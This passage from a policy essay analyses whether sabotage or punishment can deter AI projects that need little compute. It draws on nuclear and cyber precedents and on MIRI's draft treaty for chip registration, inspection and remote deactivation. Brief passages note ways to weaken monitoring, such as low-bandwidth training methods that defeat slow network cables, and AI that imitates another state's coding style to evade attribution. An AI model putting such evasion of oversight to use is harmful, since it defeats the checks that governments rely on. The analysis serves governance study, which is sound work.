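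The strike may not be the only reason the project stopped. Syria's civil war began less than four years later and would have made a large secret project very difficult. American intelligence officials were also much more confident that the building was a reactor than that it belonged to an active weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium. A programme is easier to stop if it has only one important building and still depends on foreign help.

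### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted making it. It reached computers that were not connected to the internet, probably on portable drives, and changed the speed of some centrifuges until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. Security researchers identified it in June 2010. By then it had also infected many thousands of computers elsewhere.

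Natanz was large and well known. Inspectors regularly counted its machines, so outsiders have unusually good figures. It had about 9,000 centrifuges installed in late 2009. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, and his colleagues estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of them, the 11 per cent that Abecassis cites. That estimate is not exact, because the centrifuge design was unreliable and many machines would have broken anyway.

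Iran replaced the machines within about six months. The IAEA counted roughly 3,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in November 2009 and 4,800 a year later. According to a 2012 report in *The New York Times*, the Obama administration nevertheless estimated internally that the worm had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the worm had little effect and might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant.

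The estimates differ so much partly because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the sabotage. Iran might have installed more machines, or run them better, if its engineers had not spent months looking for faults that did not seem to exist. The inspectors' counts do not measure that loss, but they show that Iran could replace a thousand specialised machines, made under sanctions, in much less time than the higher estimates of the total delay.

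Advocates of covert sabotage value it mainly for the wasted effort it causes. But the attackers at Natanz needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and they had time to acquire it because the plant operated for years. A month-long training run would give saboteurs little time to learn as much about its hardware and software.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States also struck the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attackers knew where the main sites were. Before the strikes, inspectors had visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

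NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) described a preliminary American estimate that the delay was "a few months." The White House rejected the leaked estimate and maintained that a key facility had been destroyed.

Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that, before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, the agencies thought it would need nine months to a year. Taking the middle of each range, the strikes added about six months. These periods start whenever Iran decides to build a weapon, so the agencies weren't predicting when it would have one.

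The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. After two months of war, the American estimate had not changed, so the second campaign had caused no measurable further delay. According to Slattery and colleagues, this was partly because American forces had concentrated on conventional targets. Some analysts also thought there were few nuclear targets left that bombs could destroy easily and safely.

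Iran had not regained the time it lost in 2025, which is reasonable evidence that repeated attacks can hold a programme back. However, intelligence agencies may have missed some rebuilding because inspectors no longer had access to the bombed sites.

The uranium was probably the most important thing to survive. The IAEA said in a report on 13 November 2026 that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium was unaccounted for. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA's director general had said in June that the general impression was that the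 highly enriched stockpile had not moved from Isfahan, but nobody had been able to check.

American and Israeli assessments in November 2026 differed widely. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that more than 80 per cent of Iran's "nuclear industrial base" was gone, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal*. Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than four decades at the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, said in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that Iran still had all the people and knowledge it needed, and most or all of the equipment. He thought the damage might delay Iran by only another two or three years.

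Hegseth and Asculai disagree about the equipment, but a country could lose most of its nuclear industry and still be fairly close to a bomb. Uranium becomes easier to enrich as the enrichment level rises, so enriching the existing stockpile to weapons grade would take far less work than producing it did, and one small plant might be enough. A surviving AI checkpoint would likewise reduce the work left to do.

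Iran may already have such a plant. On 12 June 2025 it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, which planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started before it could. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American attention had also turned to Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

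The threat of sabotage under MAIM is meant to persuade states to accept inspections. Since June 2025 Iran has become less willing to accept them. It argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' work as legal cover for strikes. Defenders of MAIM can point to the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection after years of sabotage, sanctions and talk of an Israeli attack, but that agreement also offered relief from sanctions. Pressure seems more likely to make a state accept inspections when the state expects to be safer or richer for complying.

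### Cloud data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the same war, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby explosion damaged a third AWS data centre in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Uptime Institute, a data centre research firm, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Iran said it had meant to hit Amazon's infrastructure. It was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop an AI project.

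AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres that can take over if another zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which standard backup plans had not allowed for. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes structural, fire and water damage, along with outages at several major banks and at Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company.

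AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work to other parts of the world. At the end of April it expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. By mid-September it had given up on restoring what remained in one of its Emirates zones and in Bahrain, where a second zone had failed in April. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* says AWS planned to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

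The physical damage therefore lasted more than six months, even for one of the richest technology companies. But many Bahrain customers recovered within weeks, because most had moved their work elsewhere before the second zone failed. Customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain were much worse off. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently.

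Local rules prevented some banks, hospitals and government agencies from moving their data out of the country. A secret AI project could make itself similarly vulnerable if its managers kept every copy of the weights in one building to prevent theft. A strike on that building could destroy months of work.

A builder with remote checkpoints would mainly need another site to run on, and a site for 100,000 chips is much harder to find than one for a thousand. In this respect, the Gulf strikes support MAIM's claim that large AI projects are vulnerable. They also suggest that cheap drones can reach at least some data centres, but they provide little evidence about whether a state would risk the same attack on a nuclear power in peacetime.

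The strikes may also make future targets harder to hit. Reuters reports that the Emirates were considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI data centre project. Iraq took similar precautions after Osirak.

### Emotet and LockBit

Police operations against criminal networks come closer to an attack on small, rented hardware. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Its operators sold other criminals access to the machines. American officials estimated that it had infected more than 1.6 million computers. In January 2021 police in eight countries took control of the several hundred servers that ran it, and in April they used the captured servers to remove Emotet from machines that were still infected.

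Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new copies of it. The police had destroyed the network, but enough of the software and expertise had survived for somebody to build another.

LockBit appeared to recover much faster. It was a criminal service that leased out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In February 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) seized 34 servers and took over LockBit's website. The group had a new site running within five days. Its leader said the police had missed some of its backup servers.

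The NCA did more lasting damage by attacking LockBit's reputation. It published details of the criminals who used the service and, in May 2024, named the man it believed was the leader. It said that LockBit's active affiliates, as the group called its customers, had fallen from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain by 73 per cent. The NCA had an interest in reporting success, and some affiliates moved to rival groups. LockBit was still releasing new software in September 2025.

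How soon a criminal network returns is a poor measure of the damage done to it. Emotet was gone for much longer than LockBit, which came back almost at once but had trouble persuading other criminals to trust it.

### Why some losses lasted

The table compares the cases by their size, how quickly the target recovered, and whether it relied on something scarce.

| Target | Footprint | Time to rebuild or recover | Scarce material |
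|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | one publicly known reactor | never rebuilt, but Iraq began a larger secret programme | reactor and fuel from France |
| al-Kibar, 2007 | one large, disguised building | no known attempt | reactor that North Korea helped to build |
| Natanz (Stuxnet), about 2009–2010 | about 9,000 centrifuges in an inspected plant | about six months to replace the broken machines | enriched uranium, which survived |
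| Iran, 2025–2026 | three known enrichment plants and other sites | unknown; about six months added to the time needed for a bomb | enriched uranium, most of which probably survived |
| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | several data centres in two countries | more than six months for the worst-hit sites; weeks for many customers | data with no copy elsewhere |
| Emotet, 2021 | several hundred servers and over a million infected computers | about ten months | none |
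| LockBit, 2024 | at least 34 servers | five days for its website | none, though it needed criminals' trust |

The reactors stayed destroyed because a foreign government had supplied them or helped to build them, and nobody replaced them. Targets recovered more quickly when they could make or rent new equipment and still had what was hardest to produce, which was uranium for Iran, data for AWS customers, and software and skill for the criminals.

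How far a programme has got may also affect whether a state rebuilds it. The Belfer Center brief suggests that a state in the early stages of nuclear research may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner and has more people with an interest in doing so. Syria fits this pattern, but Iraq had barely started in 1981 and responded by expanding its programme enormously, so these two cases can't settle whether the stage matters. Braut-Hegghammer offers the pattern only as a plausible hypothesis and adds that a target's wider security fears also affect what it does next.

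If the hypothesis is right, it is another reason to expect sabotage to do the most harm to a team still looking for a method, because that team might lose its funding after an attack. A team that already has the method is more like a state with its own centrifuges and trained engineers. In July 2026, Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* reported that former Israeli officials thought Iran had kept enough uranium, advanced centrifuges and expertise to rebuild.

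### Reactor, centrifuge hall or botnet

Today's largest AI sites are, like Osirak, expensive, visible and hard to re-equip. But the biggest companies have several such sites, and the United States is unlikely to refuse an American company replacement chips, whereas France refused to rebuild Iraq's reactor. Export controls might make chips destroyed in an attack on a Chinese site harder to replace.

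A site with a thousand chips is more like part of the centrifuge hall at Natanz. Both consist of many similar machines, and an attacker who breaks some of them has not destroyed the ability to install more. Sabotage would achieve less against the chips, though, because a builder can easily copy the data they process. A state has to mine, convert and guard the uranium for its centrifuges, and it cannot copy a stock of 440 kilograms.

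An AI project that needs little compute could recover from an attack much as a botnet does, since a few people with the right files can start again on rented machines. But a thousand H100s cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than a few dozen ordinary servers, and fewer companies rent them out. Cloud companies could also check who their customers are, so the hardware is a better point of control than it was for LockBit.

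In other ways, a small AI project would be harder to stop than a criminal network. Emotet and LockBit had to keep in contact with victims and customers, which constantly produced evidence for the police. A training run can take place offline and has no customers for the police to frighten away, although the people working on it could still turn against one another or talk to a government. Police can also disrupt a criminal network repeatedly because it has to keep operating to make money, whereas an AI builder might need only one uninterrupted month.

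## Threatening punishment when sabotage cannot stop the project

A state facing a builder who needs only one uninterrupted month could threaten something worse than the loss of a thousand chips, such as sanctions, prison or an attack on the builder's other property. This threat would not depend on the state reaching the right building in time. But the state would have to know whom to punish, and the builder would have to believe that giving up was safer.

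### What a cheap project does to the builder's choice

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, on deterring attacks against AI projects. He notes that deterrence by denial "still depends on attacking not being cheap," because someone who risks very little may as well try, even with a tiny chance of success. The same reasoning applies to someone building an AI system.

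By the earlier inequality, a builder goes ahead if

(1 − p) × G > C + q × H,

where p and q are the chances of successful sabotage and of punishment, G is the prize, C the cost and H the harm. Suppose success is worth 1,000 and sabotage works nine times in ten. An attempt is then worth 100 on average, before costs. A builder whose project costs 150 stays out even if nobody threatens to punish it. A builder whose project costs 0.1 goes ahead, and sabotage alone won't change its mind unless it works more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

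The threat of punishment can add the deterrence that sabotage lacks. If a builder who needs little compute has an even chance of being punished, the punishment must do about 200 in harm, a fifth of the prize, to deter it. The table shows the harm needed at other odds.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Harm needed if the chance of punishment is 50% | If it is 10% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
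| 99% | 20 | 99 | 990 |
| 90% | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 0% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A well-hidden project probably belongs near the bottom right, because hiding it from saboteurs also hides it from investigators. The chance of punishment, q, also depends on the deterrer's resolve. If the deterrer has an even chance of identifying the builder but would carry out the threat only one time in five, q is 10 per cent. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, the harm from punishment then has to be as large as the prize to deter the builder.

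The inequality leaves out caution, which MIRI grants might stop a leader from risking "a massive investment." A thousand chips would not be a massive investment for a government, so such caution mostly deters large projects. The threat of punishment would give a cautious leader something more serious to fear than losing the chips.

It also assumes that a government loses nothing by staying out. But a government may expect to lose 500 if a rival succeeds first, and believe that its own success would prevent this. Success is then worth 1,500 to it, and the punishment needed at even odds rises from 200 to 300.

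Fear of losing control of the AI works the other way. Suppose a builder puts the chance of this at 10 per cent and thinks it would be ten times as bad as success would be good. Completing the project is then worth

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −100,

and the builder has no reason to start, whatever anyone threatens. Persuading builders of the danger could therefore achieve more than punishment. But if thousands of groups could afford the project, the one that worries least is the likeliest to go ahead, and it may be wrong about the risk.

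### When there is little to harden

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a determined builder has to pay for protection. In the example, an attempt is worth 100, so a builder whose project costs 80 would go ahead, but not if protection cost another 30. This is a good argument about projects that already cost nearly as much as the attempt is worth. The builder whose project costs 0.1 could spend almost 100 on protection before its total cost reached the value of the attempt.

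However, hiding also makes the work harder. A secret team can't advertise for staff or ask outside experts for help, and it may lose researchers who want to publish. It may also have to avoid cloud companies that check their customers. If several teams are looking for the same method, a delay of a few months could matter more than the money spent on hiding. So the threat of punishment still hinders teams that hide, though a government used to running secret programmes might barely notice.

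The threat can steer builders towards safer methods only if the deterrer can see which method they use. If the deterrer can see only large projects, the threat gives builders a reason to prefer small projects, however dangerous they are.

### Finding out who the builder is

As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it to the saboteur. The saboteur may not need to know who is building the AI either, since a bomb destroys a data centre no matter who owns it.

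Punishment requires the deterrer to know who the builder is. The builder also has to understand what the punishment is for. A company that suffers a series of unexplained setbacks may blame a competitor or bad luck, and other potential builders will learn nothing from it.

Mueller discusses a similar problem in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, as governments have found with cyberattacks. He adds that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. But if a dangerous AI system needs little compute, a small and easily hidden training run could have enormous effects.

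The deterrer might wait until somebody used the system and then trace the harm to its source. Research on nuclear terrorism gives some grounds for optimism about this. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press asked whether a government could secretly give terrorists a bomb and escape blame. In the decade of terrorist incidents they studied, investigators identified the group responsible for 97 per cent of attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press thought it would then be fairly easy to find the state behind the group, because few countries sponsor terrorism and hardly any of those have nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They concluded that a leader who understood this would be as reluctant to give terrorists a bomb as to use one.

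An AI catastrophe would presumably lead to an equally intense investigation, with many governments helping. But the second step would be harder. A thousand chips are much easier to get than a bomb's worth of uranium, so the list of possible builders would be long. Whoever used the system might also have stolen it. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, or carry out an attack through a swarm with no clear operator. Somebody might even imitate a rival to get it punished.

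Waiting for harm is also a poor plan if the harm could be irreversible. The nuclear comparison assumes that the victim survives with its forces intact and can still retaliate, but MAIM's supporters fear an AI system that might take that ability away.

### RAND's case against threatening war

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised MAIM in March 2025 in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They objected that a state loses its programme whether it complies or defies. Threatening punishment answers this objection, because a state that defies would lose more than its programme. But the threat makes some of their other objections harder to answer.

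Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises those objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. Both sides would watch each other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

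The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker when MAIM threatens only a few frontier sites than when a project could be in any of 10,000 buildings. A state that threatens punishment does not need to hit all of those buildings, because it can choose targets it knows about, such as ports, banks or the rival's largest data centres. But carrying out the threat would mean starting a war over a project that its own intelligence service might not be able to locate.

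Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND critique as also calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." They reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. They argue that sabotage can be a proportionate response to a rival whose AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. An attack is easier to defend as proportionate when it hits only the dangerous project than when it hits a port because the project's thousand chips are in an unknown basement.

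A builder that finishes first is a particularly serious problem for punishment. Once the builder has the system, punishment will not take it away, and the deterrer may prefer to negotiate. A builder who expects this will discount the threat. The deterrer's one remaining reason to follow through would be to deter the next builder, and that reason is stronger if there are many potential builders.

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't end the mutual vulnerability created by nuclear weapons. A state could not test a disarming first strike in advance, and its rival could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep their control systems off any network. If he is right, a successful AGI builder would still have to fear punishment by a nuclear power. But AGI would also be a smaller prize, so the deterrer would have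 less reason to take extreme measures.

### Delaney's estimate for a project that needs little compute

Delaney gives reasons for and against each of the three premises behind his 25 per cent estimate.

He first asks whether China would expect to be almost totally disempowered, meaning that it would lose its status as a great power or the Communist Party would be removed from office. He thinks Chinese spies could follow American progress, but that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder. Many influential people in China also doubt that LLMs will lead to superintelligence. He suggests that China might therefore be working on different methods when American superintelligence arrives, perhaps ones that use less compute because it has fewer chips. If those methods led to a breakthrough, the United States would be the state that failed to notice.

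Delaney considers whether China would then attack. He argues that governments will take great risks to protect their sovereignty, but that attacking civilian data centres would require Chinese leaders to rethink their foreign and military policy. They might instead hope to copy or steal the American system. He notes that an attack would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

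The United States might then back down because its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining supremacy through AI, and because China would probably offer to limit its own projects in return. But American hawks might treat compromise as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

Delaney does not make the same estimate for a project that needs little compute, so the last two columns of the table use illustrative guesses. One set is pessimistic about deterrence and the other is favourable to it.

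| Premise | Delaney's estimate for a US lead | Cheap project, pessimistic guess | Cheap project, favourable guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival knows enough to expect disempowerment | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| It acts and causes at least six months' delay | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| The builder backs down | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| All three | 25% | 2% | 11% |

The pessimistic guess assumes that the rival probably doesn't know about the project, and that the builder can replace a thousand chips within weeks and may pretend to back down while carrying on elsewhere. The favourable guess assumes that the rival has a good informant and interrupts the team while it is still looking for its method, and that the builder is a government with a lot else to lose.

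Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the premises above it are true. Delaney treats his premises as largely independent, but admits that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The premises probably depend on each other more when a project needs little compute, because poor information affects every step. Even the favourable result is less than half of Delaney's, though different guesses could easily eliminate the difference.

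### Punishing a rival state

Another great power has the most to lose from retaliation, because it has cities, trade, armed forces and usually large AI campuses in known places. A deterrer could therefore threaten those campuses in response to a hidden project. This may be the best remaining use of MAIM's threats, since the other power would lose the chips it needed to run many copies of the new system, as well as those it used for ordinary business.

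But in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller discusses how to deter attacks on AI projects and thinks that damaging the attacker's AI sector in return may not be enough. He says that a state losing the race might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen." A builder with a promising hidden project could likewise accept the loss of its visible campuses.

Fearon adds that anyone who makes a serious enough threat against a nuclear power must expect it to respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. The states that could suffer the greatest punishment are therefore also the ones best able to deter others from imposing it. The deterrer might threaten only limited punishments, such as sanctions. These threats are more credible, but a government that expected to gain world dominance would probably accept the punishment.

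### Punishing a host state

A government may know about a dangerous project on its territory and allow it to continue, perhaps because it wants to use the results or does not want to confront a powerful company. The threat of punishment then targets a government that could stop the project by sending the police.

The United States has tried something similar with nuclear suppliers. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush warned North Korea that he would hold it fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material. North Korea was already helping Syria build a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. American officials made that help public in April 2008. Six months later, the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of negotiations over North Korea's own nuclear programme.

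The case shows how other priorities can make a government unwilling to punish a supplier, even one it has identified. In the notation above, a high chance of identification does not guarantee a high q. The case doesn't prove that Bush was bluffing, because the help to Syria probably began before the warning and was for a reactor, not a bomb.

Other hosts may not know that the project exists. Threatening such a government can't affect its decision to build, because it never made one. It can only give the government a reason to search. Suppose a thorough search would reduce the chance of a dangerous project on its territory from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the government faces a 50 per cent chance of suffering a harm of 200 if there is one. The search saves it

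0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1

on average, which may not pay for inspecting every office and university. The threat could also backfire. A host that discovered the project late might hide it for fear of punishment, just when other governments most needed to know.

International law distinguishes between these hosts to some extent. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. In the Corfu Channel case in 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. It said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the waters for mines, partly to collect evidence.

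A host state could miss a small AI project much more easily than a minefield laid off a coast it watches closely. On the court's reasoning, a foreign state would need evidence that the host knew about the project, and could not send in its own forces to find that evidence.

### Hosts that are "unwilling or unable" to act

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but it preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Some governments think this right allows them to attack an armed group in another country when that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The United States relied on this argument in 2014, when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. It said Syria had shown that it could not and would not deal with the group itself.

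Britain, Australia and Turkey have made similar arguments. Mexico, Brazil and other governments have questioned them, fearing that the doctrine lets powerful states decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether self-defence covers large attacks by irregular forces, so the dispute remains open.

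Even if the doctrine is valid, it would be difficult to apply to an AI project. It concerns groups that have attacked somebody or are about to, and training a model is not in itself an armed attack. Mueller notes, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that pre-emptive war against an imminent attack may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't. A deterrer would have to argue that finishing the model was practically the same as launching an attack. That might be plausible if the builder had announced plans to use the model as a weapon, but not if a company claimed to be making a research assistant.

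A defender of preventive force could say that the law was written for slower dangers, and that governments will break it if they think their survival is at stake. Norms might shift, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, between great powers that see each other's projects as equally threatening. Smaller countries would have less reason to accept a rule allowing preventive attacks, since it is more likely to get them bombed than to protect them.

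The phrase "unwilling or unable" also combines two cases that call for different treatment. An unwilling government might respond to a threat, but a government that lacks the inspectors or expertise to find a small project needs help. Punishing it would leave it even less able to find the project.

### Punishing companies and small groups

A large company may be easier to deter than a state, because it can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also has other business to protect, and a government that controls its main markets can fine it, ban its products or prosecute its managers. These threats work best when the company's own government wants the project stopped. A foreign government may be able to do little more than ban the company from its markets, and the company might not sell anything there.

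A start-up has less to lose. Suppose everything it owns is worth 50 on the scale where success is worth 1,000. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, the threatened harm has to be about 100 even if punishment is certain, so taking all the company's assets wouldn't be enough. Prison for those responsible would be a heavier penalty, but a foreign government usually can't impose it without the host country's help.

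Small groups are even harder to deter, particularly if their members are willing to die for a cause. Fearon considers the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups a bigger physical danger from AGI than conquest by a great power. He thinks the United States, China and other leading AI states may share an interest in containing that spread, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But he expects monitoring to be much harder in biology and chemistry, because so much legitimate research uses the same tools.

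If governments do share that interest, threatening one another over small groups may be a mistake. They would be more likely to find such a group if they cooperated. Cooperation would also let the host country's police arrest the members, which carries much less risk of war than a foreign attack.

### Giving builders a reason to stop

Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step contains a promise not to shoot if they stop. The earlier inequality leaves out this promise because it assumes that a builder who gives up will be safe. A fuller version is

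(1 − p) × G > C + (q − r) × H + R,

where r is the chance that the builder suffers the punishment even if it gives up, and R is the value of any reward it expects for doing so.

With r at zero and q at 50 per cent, the builder that needs little compute had to face a threat of about 200. If it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being punished even if it stops, building raises that chance by only 20 percentage points, and the threat has to be about 500. A reward of 50 for stopping would lower that to about 250. Unreliable intelligence therefore weakens deterrence in two ways, because some guilty builders escape punishment and some innocent ones are punished.

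Libya shows why a government might doubt such a promise. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States, which then helped end Libya's isolation. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government has cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons, although the intervention was not about Libya's old weapons programmes.

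AI makes promises harder to believe because the party making them might later become much stronger. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do now that would restrain it after it had gained supremacy. He mentions that the rules for American AI systems could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build an AI without this safeguard, but he thinks the United States may not want to limit itself so much. If training such a system took little compute, China would also have to worry that somebody had secretly trained a second one without these rules.

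Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that deterrence can't be separated from reassurance, because a state decides whether to attack by comparing war with the peace it expects. His example is Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 partly out of strategic desperation. He adds that reputations change slowly and that other governments pay more attention to actions than to words. He also says that rewards work best if they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well, since each side then has something to lose by breaking the agreement.

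The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons relies partly on incentives. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. An equivalent offer for AI might include cheap use of the best systems, a share of the medicines and other products they help create, relief from sanctions, or promises not to attack a country's ordinary data centres.

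Mueller warns that sharing technology may calm a rival's suspicions while making the rival more capable of attack. If a method needs little compute, sharing it could give the rival nearly everything required to build the system. Governments could share what a system produces without sharing the method or the weights, but a recipient would then depend on the supplier and might want its own system for that reason.

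Mazarr goes further, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one side control over the other. Both countries would stay competitive in AI, watch each other closely and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, to discourage conflict and protect the industry's progress from disruption.

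These proposals conflict with MAIM, which calls for the main projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary limits without a way to detect and stop violations, and they think the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to create one. Their objection is strong where both sides can inspect large sites. Neither approach has a way to detect and stop violations by small hidden projects, but a country can strengthen its own defences without knowing who is building what. If Mazarr is wrong that progress will be gradual, though, a sudden breakthrough might leave the country too little time to do so.

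When thousands of groups could start a project, a government that pays one of them to stop also gives others a reason to start, or to pretend that they have. Offering benefits to every country that stays out, as the nuclear treaty does, avoids rewarding those who make the most alarming threats, but it does little to influence a private group whose government has already accepted the bargain.

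## Controlling chips before a breakthrough and collecting them after it

A government can punish only the builders it can identify, but all builders need chips, so governments could try to control the chips regardless of who owns them or why. They could limit how many chips factories make, register existing chips, concentrate them at monitored sites, check that they stay there, switch off any that go missing and seize any that their owners fail to declare. Nearly all chips come from a handful of factories, so they are easier to control there than to find later, when a thousand of them could be hidden in a rented basement.

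### MIRI's proposed agreement

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Abecassis had wanted MAIM's red line moved back to hardware, and the draft shows what that would involve.

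It sets limits on training by total FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | no permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | the developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | banned |

A stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, since many of these are already public and nobody can withdraw them. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the main cap in 2024. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they chose a compute limit below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods.

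The hardware rules are meant to make the training cap enforceable. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

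Each government would have 120 days to find and register every such set on its territory. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. After that, moving chips would require two weeks' notice and official approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

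The coalition would also monitor chip factories and close any that it could not monitor. It could cap yearly production to stop members stockpiling, and it would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

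Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. They could also fit slow network cables to hinder training, which normally moves far more data between chips than inference does. But training methods such as DiLoCo need far less of that traffic, so they would make slow cables a much weaker safeguard.

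The draft also allows for remote deactivation, so the coalition could disable chips whose use it couldn't verify. The technology isn't ready, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a competent government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off.

### From inspections to force

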